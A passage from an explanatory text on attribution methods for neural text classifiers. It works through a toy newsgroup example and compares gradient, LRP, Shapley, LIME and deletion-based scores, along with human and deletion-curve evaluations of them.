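$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{(a_i-\bar a_i)\,w_{ij}}{a'_j-\bar a'_j \pm \epsilon},$$

where the bars mark values from the baseline run. In the filter with the constant of −1, the total before ReLU rises by 4, from −1 to 3, and the output rises by 3. Each word supplied 2 of the 4 and so gets half of 3, the same 1.5 as before. With a zero baseline and a winner-take-all rule for max-pooling, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients always agree on this network. Poerner and colleagues' measurements fit this too, since the two methods had identical accuracies of 0.87, 0.89 and 0.80 in the three tests. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Sarpong and Commey warn that the agreement breaks down in networks with features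 such as attention or skip connections, which current language models have.

### Removing words

Perturbation methods need no access to weights or gradients. The simplest one removes a single word and records the drop in the class score:

$$R_t = s_k(\text{post}) - s_k(\text{post without word } t).$$

Omission removes a word and closes the gap. Occlusion replaces the word with an all-zero embedding, so the words on either side do not become neighbours. Both methods require one run of the network per word, or up to 400 runs for a newsgroup post.

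In the example, this gives 1 for "orbit", 0 for "henry" and −1 for "sickness". These add up to 0, although the score is 2. Poerner and colleagues also tried removing, in turn, each run of three or seven words that contains the word, and averaging the changes. This can account for a repeated word, which single deletions miss, but only if the repeat is nearby.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the words are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the words in the set $S$ are present, less the score of an empty post. The Shapley value of word $t$ in a post of $L$ words is

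$$\phi_t = \sum_{S\not\ni t}\frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{t\})-v(S)\big].$$

A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the words enter the post one by one, taken over every possible order. "Orbit" adds 3 if it enters before "henry" and 1 if it enters after, so its Shapley value is 2. "Henry" adds 2 if it enters before "orbit" and 0 if it enters after, so it gets 1. "Sickness" always adds −1. The scores add up to 2 again.

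The formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable words must get equal scores, a word that never changes the output must get 0, and a word's score in the sum of two games must be the sum of its scores in the two games. The exact calculation needs $2^L$ runs of the network, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. Programs therefore average over randomly drawn orders, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, another widely used approximation, draws random subsets of the words and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. If it used every subset, the linear model's weights would equal the Shapley values exactly.

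A network with one-word filters, such as CNN1, allows a shortcut. Because the scores for a sum of games add up, each filter can be handled separately. Sort the filter's values in the post from highest to lowest as $h_{(1)} \ge h_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge h_{(L)}$, with $h_{(L+1)} = 0$. The word in place $r$ gets

$$\phi_{(r)} = \sum_{m=r}^{L}\frac{h_{(m)}-h_{(m+1)}}{m},$$

which the class weight then multiplies. For filter A this gives "orbit" $(3-2)/1 + (2-0)/2 = 2$ and "henry" $2/2 = 1$. The words share the part of the maximum that each of them could have supplied, and the leader keeps the rest. Exact Shapley values for CNN1 would therefore cost little more than sorting up to 400 numbers for each of its 600 filters. In CNN2 a filter's value depends on pairs of words, and the shortcut fails.

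### Fitting a simple model around the post

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also works from altered copies of the text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the post as a list of the distinct words it contains. The program draws a random number, keeps that many of the words, chosen at random, and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this for thousands of samples and gives each one a weight

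$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the sample and the full post, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A selection procedure called the lasso then picks a fixed number $K$ of words, and an ordinary least-squares fit gives each of them a coefficient, which is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues explain class probabilities rather than class scores. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

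The result of such a fit depends heavily on how we weight the subsets. If we use all subsets of the words, weight them equally, and include a constant in the linear model, "orbit" gets 2, "henry" 1 and "sickness" −1, the same as the Shapley values. The fitted constant is 0.5, so the linear model predicts 2.5 for the full post, while the network gives 2. They differ because no linear model can reproduce a maximum exactly.

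Suppose instead that each missing word multiplies a sample's weight by $w$, a simplified version of LIME's rule. "Orbit" then gets $1 + 2w/(1+w)$ and "henry" gets $2w/(1+w)$. With $w = 1$ these are 2 and 1, as before, and with $w = 0.5$ they are 1.67 and 0.67. As $w$ approaches 0, only the samples with a single missing word still matter, and the scores approach 1 and 0, the same as deleting one word at a time. In LIME, the width $\sigma$ controls this weighting, so changing it moves the scores between two quite different quantities.

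The match between Shapley values and an equally weighted fit is also limited to two competing words. With a second "orbit" and each occurrence treated as a separate feature, the Shapley values are 7/6 for each "orbit" and 2/3 for "henry", which sum to filter A's value of 3. The equally weighted fit gives 1, 1 and 0.5, known in game theory as Banzhaf values, which sum to 2.5. LIME would avoid this case because it switches off all occurrences of a word together, so its values would again be 2 and 1. LRP would give the full value of 3 to one of the two occurrences of "orbit".

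Dropping random words from a text disrupts the word order that filters covering several words depend on. Poerner and colleagues therefore designed LIMSSE, a version of LIME that samples unbroken stretches of one to six words. They draw 3,000 stretches per text and fit a linear model to the network's class scores, class probabilities or predicted class.

Using short stretches also changes what the scores measure. If there were one more word between "henry" and "orbit", no stretch would contain both, and a fit to the class scores would give "orbit" 3 and "henry" 2. Each of these words gets what it would contribute without the other, and the three scores add up to 4, twice what the network computed. LIMSSE is good at finding every phrase the network responds to, but its scores are a poor guide to how much each phrase added in a long post.

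### How much LIME varies from run to run

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same post can produce different lists. Zhang, Song and colleagues measured this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) by running LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. They used two naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a fixed weight for each word. One separated electronics from cryptography posts with 92% accuracy, and the other atheism from Christianity posts with 91%.

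For one post in the electronics and cryptography pair, LIME selected the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", in every run. In the atheism and Christianity pair, where it selected six words per run, the words varied between runs, and many of the frequent ones had no evident connection to either topic.

The word contributions in a naive Bayes classifier can be read directly from the model, so the changes between runs came from LIME's sampling. This probably happened because many words had similar, small weights, and which ones appeared in the list depended on the sample. More samples would reduce the variation, while fixing the random seed would only hide it. A stable list can still be wrong, because a method can repeat the same mistake in every run.

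Zhang and colleagues also varied the sampling distance on artificial data, which a decision tree split into regions, each with different relevant features. With LIME's default setting for numerical data, the explanation of a point in one region consisted mostly of the features that defined the regions. When they used a tenth of the default spread, the explanation identified the three features that mattered in that region.

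### One post, several correct answers

| Method | "orbit" | "henry" | "sickness" | Sum | Work per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient, filter weights of length 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | One backward pass |
| LRP, vanishing stabiliser | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Often 50 backward passes |
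| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Two forward passes, one backward |
| Deleting one word at a time | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | One forward pass per word |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | $2^L$ forward passes, or a sample |
| Equally weighted linear fit | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | $2^L$ forward passes, or a sample |

Every row in this table is correct, but the methods measure different things. A score of 3 for "orbit" means that the word supplied 3 of the terms that the network added up. Deletion gives 1 because the sci.space score would fall by 1 if the post's author had left the word out. The 2 is the average amount the word adds when any of the other words might be missing too. The squared gradient measures how steeply the score would change if the embedding changed slightly. The signed methods agree on "sickness" because no other word competes with it in filter B.

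The choice of method matters when someone wants to know, for example, whether the network responds to the name "henry". LRP and deletion both give it 0, which is correct for this post, but the name could add 2 to the score of a post that doesn't mention orbits. Shapley values give it 1 and so reveal a dependence that the other methods miss. But someone whose post went to the wrong group and who wants to know which word to change needs the deletion result.

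### Baseline, target and unit

Even a single method gives different scores with different settings. Sarpong and Commey show how the choice of baseline affects integrated gradients, using $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Starting from a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives each variable a score of one half. Starting from (1, 0), it gives $x_2$ the full score of 1, because only $x_2$ changes along the path.

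The same thing happens in the newsgroup example if the baseline keeps "henry" and blanks out every other word. Filter A starts at 2, and "orbit" takes over only for the last third of the path, so it gets 1 instead of 3. "Henry" gets 0 because it never changes. With this baseline, integrated gradients measures the effect of deleting "orbit". Shapley values require a similar choice about how to treat an absent word, which matters most when words tend to occur together.

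The target class also has to be stated, because a word's score depends on it. "Sickness" gets −1 for sci.space, but if filter B had a weight of 1 for sci.med, the word would get 2 for that class and −3 for the margin of sci.space over sci.med. With integrated gradients, the predicted class may change along the path. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a study of attribution for tabular data, therefore fixes the target at the class predicted for the actual input. If the target changed along the path, the scores would no longer add up to the difference from the baseline.

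Explaining the probability instead of the class score brings in all the other classes:

$$\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x_{i,t}} = P_k\left(\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_{i,t}}-\sum_m P_m\,\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right).$$

With two classes, the gradient of the probability $P_k$ is the gradient of the margin times $P_k(1-P_k)$. This factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it becomes tiny when the network is confident. If removing a word lowers the margin from 1 to 0, the probability changes by 0.23, but if removing it lowers the margin from 7 to 6, the probability changes by less than 0.002. LIME's coefficients for a confidently classified post can therefore be very small even for important words.

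Poerner and colleagues compared the class score and the probability as targets for gradient times input on convolutional networks. On newsgroup posts, the top word came from the correct part of the text 89% of the time with the class score and 81% with the probability. On Yelp reviews, which have only two classes, the class score reached 86% and the probability 95%. They suggest that a two-class network need not keep its two scores separate, because it can mark a review as positive by lowering the negative score. The positive score alone misses that evidence, but the margin between the two scores includes it. For twenty newsgroups, the class score is the better default.

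Processing the scores after computing them can undo a method's advantages. *AGOP-IxG* takes the absolute value of every score and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is reasonable for ranking features by size. In a heatmap of the example post, however, the absolute values would make "sickness" look like support for sci.space.

A word's score can also depend on whether it is scored alone or as part of a phrase. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, explained a classifier that estimates from an American football fan's online comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment. As a single word, "game" had a typical Shapley score of −0.006. When they grouped words into short phrases to save computing time, "bad game" scored −0.022, which suggests that some of the negative score for "game" came from the words around it.

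### Choosing among the methods

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi applied deletion, Shapley values and LIME to the same classifier, using 23,801 comments from 12 forums. The three methods agreed on the obvious words but ranked others differently. LIME linked "announcers" and "commentators" to winning, because fans defend a successful team against criticism, but Shapley values for single words did not highlight either word. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi consider LIME a decent compromise between deletion, which is unstable, and Shapley values, which take a lot of computation. They had no independent record of what the classifier used, so their study cannot show which method's list was more accurate.

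Other comparisons do not agree on a best method. *PLEX* (2025) summarises two studies. One found gradient methods and LRP consistent on BERT, and the other, on detecting misogyny, found Shapley values and an occlusion method more faithful. In *Playing the network backward*, LIME located the object in an image better than LRP but did worse when the test removed the top-scoring pixels.

Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn nothing about the model from most such disagreements. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and note that methods with different baselines or definitions of absence compute different quantities. They would treat a disagreement as a finding only after checking that both methods explain the same output over the same units, that their baselines and definitions of absence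 match, and that neither has a large approximation error. The example supports this advice. The two scores for "orbit", 3 and 1, differ because only the deletion score leaves "henry" in place.

The choice of scoring method also depends on how the reader plans to use the score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (2026) changed each of 116 features extracted from a language model's internal activity and compared the effect with the feature's scores. Approximate Shapley values and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect when the classifier being explained was linear, and about 0.28 when it was a small neural network. They did not reliably predict the direction of the effect for either classifier. The linear classifier's weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

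A likely reason is that the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever it is below average, yet increasing it would still raise the output. The score is therefore useful for explaining the current output, and the signed weight or gradient for deciding which way to change a feature.

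## Why sensible-looking words do not show that an explanation is right

The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in 20 Newsgroups, 11 of them in sci.electronics. In one post there, the writer asks whether radio frequencies can measure distance, and the sender line names Joel Kolstad. Poerner and colleagues used LRP to explain why their convolutional network had put the post in sci.electronics. LRP marked the surname as evidence, but a human annotator who had marked the relevant words in the same post left it unmarked.

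The annotator was looking for words that show a reader what the post is about, while LRP divides up a score that the network computed, so this result does not show that LRP made a mistake. A network trained to predict newsgroup names can lower its error by learning to associate the surname "Kolstad" with sci.electronics, and Poerner and colleagues think that theirs probably did. On a one-layer network like theirs, LRP gives almost the same scores as the exact trace, so if it gave "Kolstad" a positive score, the name added to the score for sci.electronics. That would not show whether the network would have chosen another group without the name.

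An explanation can disagree with a person's choice of words for several reasons. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that the explanation method may be poor, but the model may also be inaccurate or reason differently from people. Agreement is ambiguous too, because a program that looked up words in an electronics dictionary would match the annotator on most posts, yet it would mark the same words for every network, including one that had learned only surnames.

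### Topical words and names

The most influential comparison of this kind on the newsgroup corpus is between CNN2, the two-word network, and the linear bag-of-words classifier. Arras and colleagues picked a newsgroup, ran LRP for that group's score on every test post, including posts from other groups, and kept the thirty words with the highest relevance.

CNN2's list for sci.space begins with "spacecraft" and "orbit" and also includes "NASA", "Mars" and "moon". The sci.med list includes "symptoms" and "treatments", and the comp.graphics list includes "raytracing" and "polygon". Some of the words in these lists never occur in the training posts.

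The linear classifier's lists contain some odd entries. For sci.space, "pat" ranks seventh, "henry" thirteenth and "nicho" twentieth, because all three are concentrated in that group's training posts. "Pat" appears in 16 of the twenty groups, but 54.1% of its occurrences are in sci.space. The share for "henry" is 79.1%, and "nicho" appears in only nine posts, all from sci.space. The pronoun "she" ranks twentieth for sci.med because one test post there contains it 18 times.

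Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is subjectively better at identifying relevant words and that it produces better explanations. The lists suggest that CNN2's evidence is closer to what a person would use, which is a point in its favour as a classifier, but they don't show that its explanations are more accurate.

The linear classifier's explanations are about as accurate as an explanation can be, because its class score is a plain weighted sum. The only arbitrary choice is how to handle the constant, which Arras and colleagues divide equally among the distinct words in the post. This doesn't change how the words in a post rank, though it could change the sign of a very small contribution. "Henry" is on the list because the classifier uses "henry", so replacing it with "orbit" would make the list look more sensible but also make it false.

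The same confusion affects how Arras and colleagues read one of their heatmaps. In a post from sci.space, the linear classifier counted "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against sci.med, which they call a mistake. The classifier may well be wrong to count those words that way, but if their contributions are negative, a correct heatmap has to show them as negative, and anyone deciding whether to use the classifier would want to see that.

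*Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* also infers explainability from coherence. In that 2019 study, seven graduate students marked LIME explanations of two sentiment networks as coherent or incoherent. A higher share of coherent explanations for one network could mean that it had learned better evidence, but it does not show whether LIME described either network correctly.

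The lists also do not prove that CNN2 ignores names. They contain only the thirty highest-ranked words, and a name could rank fortieth. Max-pooling also keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a name can be missed when another word produces a stronger one, as "orbit" did with "henry" in the invented post. There is still reason to expect CNN2 to rely less on individual posters. Its embeddings came from other text and stayed fixed during training, so a filter that responds to "henry" will tend to respond to other first names used in similar contexts, while the linear classifier can give each name its own weight. This makes the difference between the two models plausible, but a proper test would remove the names and measure how each model's output changes.

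Whether a name looks reasonable also depends on what the reader knows. In *An Explainable Probabilistic Classifier for Categorical Data Inspired to Quantum Physics* (2021), people rated words from newsgroup explanations as relevant, neutral or not relevant to a group. One explanation for rec.sport.baseball picked out team and player names, which the paper describes as very specific and related to the class. Someone who had never followed baseball might have rejected those names. Similarly, a regular reader of sci.space might have accepted "henry" as relevant to that group.

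### An index of explanatory power

Arras and colleagues also wanted a number for how well each model can be explained, and proposed an explanatory power index. For each test post, they first compute the relevance scores for the class that the model predicted. They then use the scores to condense the post into a summary vector. For the network this is a weighted sum of the word embeddings,

$$d_i = \sum_t R_t\,x_{i,t},$$

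where $R_t$ is the relevance of the $t$-th word. A finer version gives each number in each embedding its own relevance, $R_{i,t}$, in place of $R_t$. For the linear classifier, the summary vector is simply a list with one relevance score for each word in the vocabulary.

Next they scale every vector to length one and split the posts in half. Each post in one half gets the most common label among its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other half. The index is the accuracy of these labels, averaged over ten random splits, using the $K$ that gives the best result.

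| Weights in the summary vector | CNN2 embeddings | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, one score per embedding number | 0.8076 | not applicable |
| LRP, one score per word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| Word-frequency weights, no classifier | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| Equal weights, no classifier | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

Arras and colleagues report that CNN2 has higher explanatory power than the linear classifier, at 0.8076 against 0.7978. The difference is significant at the 0.10 level, which is a lenient standard. The result also depends on using the finer version of the summary vector. CNN2 falls to 0.7847, below the linear classifier, when the vector is built from the single score per word that a heatmap shows.

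A more basic problem is that the summary vectors contain information about the model's prediction, because the relevance scores explain the predicted class. A fake explanation method could ignore the text and return one fixed vector for every post that CNN2 assigned to sci.space, another for every post assigned to sci.med, and so on. A post's nearest neighbours would then be other posts with the same prediction, most of which belong to that group. The vote would nearly always match CNN2's prediction, so the index would be close to CNN2's accuracy of 0.80, which is as good as the index for the real explanations.

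The index measures how well the summary vectors sort posts by newsgroup, which could help with searching or mapping a collection, two uses that Arras and colleagues have in mind. But it doesn't compare the relevance scores with the computation they are supposed to explain. It doesn't penalise the linear classifier for using "henry", since a name that occurs mostly in sci.space helps group the space posts.

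### Comparing explanations with words that people marked

The annotation that left out "Kolstad" comes from *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* by Mohseni and Ragan (2018). They asked two electrical engineers and two physicians to read posts from sci.electronics and sci.med and mark the words without which a reader could not recognise the main topic. The experts saw no explanations from any model, so a program's choices could not influence them and the annotations were reusable. For the same reason, the annotations contain no information about what a particular model does.

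Poerner and colleagues scored explanation methods against these annotations, using 188 posts from the test set. For each network, they discarded the posts it misclassified, which left between 137 and 150. A method earned a point if its top-scoring word was on the human list for that post.

| Method on the convolutional network | Top word on the human list |
|---|---|
| LIMSSE, fitted to class scores | 0.82 |
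| LRP | 0.79 |
| Gradient norm | 0.74 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.65 |
| Random word | 0.08 |

Sensitivity analysis scores each word by its squared gradient norm, so the gradient norm ranks words in the same order. With so few posts, each of the higher accuracies has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between LRP and the gradient norm could well be due to chance.

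The large gap between these methods and the random baseline is informative, because a network that classifies most electronics posts correctly presumably uses some words about electronics, and a good method should find them. On one recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, the gradient norm scored 0.07 and LRP 0.74. A method that does no better than chance on an accurate network is suspect. But among methods that score reasonably well, a higher score need not mean a better method, because a method that correctly put "Kolstad" first would lose the point.

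Discarding the misclassified posts also removed the cases where a correct explanation should differ most from a human list. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a film review that praises Steve Martin as a comedian but complains that the film isn't funny. A neural network classified it as positive, and the explanation highlighted "funniest" and "hilarious". Someone marking why the review is negative would more likely choose "disappointment". The highlighted words misrepresent the review's opinion of the film, but they suggest why the network misclassified it.

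Mohseni and Ragan apply the same idea to photographs and interpret disagreement as a fault in the explanation. They compared LIME's explanations of an image classifier with outlines drawn by ten people. Of the area that LIME highlighted, 39% was also in the human outlines (precision), and LIME found 58% of what people had outlined (recall). They take the low precision as a sign that LIME highlighted irrelevant regions, such as two patches of background in a picture of a cat. LIME may have been wrong, but it is also possible that the classifier responded to the background.

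More recent work does not always separate plausibility from faithfulness either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, includes instructions for annotators to score explanations for plausibility, faithfulness and complexity from 1 to 5. For each text, the annotators get the highlighted words and the model's predicted label. That is enough to judge plausibility but not faithfulness, because it doesn't show how the model reached the label. In the study's automatic measures, agreement with human-marked words had a correlation of −0.28 with how much the prediction weakens when the top words are removed, which doesn't support using one quality as a substitute for the other.

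*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) assumes that words chosen by medical experts are plausible reasons for a diagnosis, then tests whether a model gives the same prediction from those words alone. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that results on this kind of test did not predict whether using human-marked words in training would improve a classifier.

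### Asking people to guess the class

A researcher can test an explanation by what people can work out from it, rather than by whether it looks right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this with convolutional networks that resembled the newsgroup ones but had an extra hidden layer. One network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. The reviews were judged by 367 crowd workers, and the abstracts by 121 people with university training in relevant subjects. Their answers gave the explanation method scores between −1 (confident and wrong) and 1 (confident and right).

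In one task, participants saw only the top three words or phrases and guessed which class the network had predicted. LIME did best, scoring 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts. With single words, LRP scored 0.13 on the reviews, little better than random words, and 0.26 on the abstracts, slightly worse than random phrases. With phrases, its scores rose to 0.26 and 0.44.

This is a poor result for LRP as a way of explaining predictions to people, but weak evidence about its accuracy. In one example, its top three words for a positive prediction were "are", "not" and "6", from which hardly anyone could guess the class. But the network's filters cover two to four words, so a word that looks negative can add to a positive score as part of a phrase, as "go wrong" did in the Yelp reviews. LIME may also have had an advantage on the Amazon reviews because it explained the probability, which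 includes the effect of evidence against the other class, while LRP explained only the class score. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing LRP's words together with their context.

Guessing tasks have the same weakness as the explanatory power index. A method given the model's predicted class can choose words typical of that class and lead people to the right answer without describing the model's computation. *MAIRE* (2020) had people infer the class of newsgroup posts from ten words, and its proposed method performed best on that corpus. The experiment used ten posts and only four newsgroups, because the researchers thought twenty labels were too many to show a person. Even a larger experiment would mainly have measured how typical the words were of each class.

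Nguyen showed crowd workers whole posts from the atheism and Christianity groups, with ten or twenty words highlighted, and asked them to guess a neural network's output. To make it harder to guess correctly just by reading the post, Nguyen sampled correct and incorrect predictions separately and made clear that the system could be wrong. On the newsgroup posts, 406 workers gave 7,200 judgements. Across the study, human performance correlated only moderately with the effect of deleting the highlighted words, and other factors also influenced the judgements.

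Results from newer models make it even harder to rank the methods by human performance. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) recruited 800 crowd workers to guess the labels of film reviews and news items from the 5 to 40 top-ranked words. The classifier was BERT. On the film reviews, integrated gradients scored 82.3 out of 100. LIME, which had come first on the convolutional networks in 2019, scored 39.0, below the 42.9 for random words.

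The difference may not be due to the networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave LIME 5,000 samples per text, while Lu and colleagues left every method at its default settings. The scoring also differed. In the 2019 task, participants had to guess the model's prediction, even if it was wrong. Lu and colleagues compared the guesses with the true label, so a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction could lower a method's score.

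*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) compares the sentences that two convolutional networks highlighted in film reviews. When both networks were wrong, one tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other highlighted more sentences that supported the correct answer. A reader who knew the correct label would probably prefer the second network's highlights, even though those sentences don't explain why it chose the wrong label.

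### When human judgement is the right test

If an explanation is meant to help people, people should judge it. Mohseni and Ragan argue that any evaluation of whether people can understand a model must include human feedback, and Lu and colleagues would leave the final decision about interpretability to humans. They are right about interpretability. A full trace of CNN2 would be faithful, but it may list hundreds of phrases, which would be of little use to someone with a minute to check a decision.

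People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that, between two explanations of similar quality, participants tended to choose the one with more highlighted text. Some also rated an explanation lower because a highlighted phrase crossed a sentence boundary. It is better to give people a task and measure how well they do it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they had crowd workers clean up a newsgroup classifier.

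Explanations did badly at helping people find the worse of two models. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants the same text with highlights from two networks that had predicted the same class, and asked which network was more reasonable. For the Amazon reviews, the worse network had trained for only one pass through the data and had an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of 0.81, against 0.90 for the other. No explanation method did significantly better than random highlighting on these reviews. For the abstracts, phrases chosen by LRP helped a little when both networks were correct, with a score of 0.24.

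Explanations did not reliably help people correct the network's uncertain predictions. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and evidence for and against the prediction, but not the text. When the network was wrong, they were mostly wrong too, and every explanation method had a negative average score on those cases.

An explanation can still help, as it did with one abstract. The network assigned a probability of 0.48 to physics and only 0.07 to computer science, the correct class. LRP's evidence for physics included the machine learning phrases "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". These made no sense as reasons for choosing physics, and the participant confidently chose computer science.

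## Testing scores by deleting words

If a network relied on a word, its output should change when the word disappears from the post. A deletion test applies this idea to a whole ranking of words. It compares the relevance scores with the network's behaviour and needs no human judge. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on the complete post and choose the class to explain.
2. Compute a relevance score for every word.
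3. Sort the words by score, usually with the highest first.
4. Delete the first word on the list and run the network again, then delete the second word as well, and so on, recording the output each time.
5. Repeat step 4 with the words in random order and compare the two curves.

Deleting enough words will change almost any prediction, so the test needs a random deletion order for comparison. A ranking is informative only if deleting words in its order changes the output faster than deleting them at random.

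### Three experiments on newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues ran two deletion experiments on CNN2 in their first paper. In the second, they added a third experiment and ran all three on CNN1, CNN2 and CNN3. They used the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words after cleaning and deleted up to 50 words from each. Fifty words is half the length of the shortest posts and an eighth of the length of the longest. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. They computed the scores once, on the complete post, and recorded the accuracy over all posts after each deletion.

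| Posts | Class explained | Deletion order | What a good ranking does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest score first | Lowers accuracy quickly from 100% |
| Wrongly classified | True class | Lowest score first | Raises accuracy quickly from 0% |
| Wrongly classified | Class the network predicted | Highest score first | Raises accuracy quickly from 0% |

Deleting words by their LRP scores changed the accuracy most in all three experiments. In the first experiment, deleting words by their squared gradients also changed the accuracy more than random deletion did, so squared gradients can be used to find words that matter. In the second, deleting the words with the lowest squared gradients had less effect than deleting words at random.

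Squared gradients have no sign. The lowest ones are mostly zeros, from words that max-pooling did not select for any filter, and deleting those words hardly affects the network. The lowest LRP scores are negative, so deleting the words with those scores helps the network correct its mistakes. Random deletion removes some of these negative-scoring words by chance.

For the random curves, Arras and colleagues drew ten random sequences of 50 words from each post. The standard deviation of the accuracy stayed below 0.0141. They also tried drawing only from words with a word2vec embedding, since the other words' vectors are already zero, and got almost the same curves.

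These experiments give good evidence that signed contributions describe this network better than squared gradients do, but they reveal little about how LRP compares with the other methods. Gradient times input would have produced nearly the same curves, because it almost coincides with LRP on a one-layer ReLU network. Arras and colleagues did not test Shapley values or scores from single deletions. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a post can lose most of its margin without changing class.

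In the first experiment, accuracy fell faster for CNN2 and CNN3 than for CNN1, whichever method ranked the words. Arras and colleagues suggest that a blank makes the surrounding words harder for the wider filters to interpret. They take this as weak evidence that those filters respond to phrases as well as isolated words.

The way the test handles repeated words may also explain part of the gap between the curves. In CNN1, deleting one of two occurrences of "orbit" changes nothing, and both LRP and squared gradients rank the other one far down the list. In CNN2, the occurrences usually have different neighbours and get different values, so deleting the one with the highest value lowers the maximum at least a little. Deleting all occurrences of a word together would show how much of the gap comes from repeats.

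### From curves to single numbers

An accuracy curve describes a method over many posts. For single decisions, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced two measures that have since become standard. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, and it measures agreement with those passages separately from faithfulness.

The measures apply to a rationale, a set $r$ of words that an explanation selects. Let $P_k$ be the probability of the class the network predicted for the full text $x$. That class stays fixed throughout. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is missing, and sufficiency is the drop when nothing but the rationale remains:

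$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P_k(x) - P_k(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P_k(x) - P_k(r).$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that a higher score would be better. Suppose a network gives a post a 0.9 probability of belonging to sci.space, which falls to 0.3 without the five highlighted words and to 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they do not claim that these are the best possible measures.

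A heatmap ranks words instead of selecting a set, so a tester has to decide how many words to count as the rationale. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids that choice by averaging over every number of deletions. In the notation of Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_{1:i})\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of words, $f$ is the output and $r_{1:i}$ contains the first $i$ words in the deletion order. Edin and colleagues call the result comprehensiveness when the highest scores go first and sufficiency when the lowest go first.

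Suppose one filter outputs 3 for "shuttle" and 2 for "rocket", and a second outputs 1.5 for "telescope". Both filters have a weight of 1 for sci.space, and every other value is zero, so the class score is 4.5. LRP assigns 3 to "shuttle", 1.5 to "telescope" and 0 to "rocket". Deleting the words in that order lowers the score to 3.5, 2 and 0. The drops from the original score are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which average 2.67. In the opposite order, the drops are 0, 1.5 and 4.5, which average 2.

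### Text unlike the training text

A post with fifty blanks may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output could then reflect how it handles damaged text rather than how it processed the original. Hase, Xie and Bansal raise this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), and argue for replacing words in ways that keep the text similar to the training data.

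In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng and colleagues shortened texts by input reduction, which keeps removing the least important words for as long as the network's prediction stays the same. People were less accurate on the reduced texts, even though the networks' predictions had not changed. Feng and colleagues attribute the networks' behaviour to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes in the input.

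A few words that mean nothing to a reader could get an excellent sufficiency score. That alone would not make the explanation unfaithful. The harder problem is that the network might assign the reduced text to the same class as the full text but reach that class in a different way.

The objection is weaker than usual for the newsgroup networks because they represent unknown words as zeros, so their training data already contained blanks. In CNN1, each filter gives a blank the value $b_j$, the filter's constant. The output is therefore the same as for a shorter post without the word, unless $b_j$ is larger than the values of all the remaining words for some filter. In CNN2, a blank leaves half-phrases behind, but so did every unknown word next to a known one in training.

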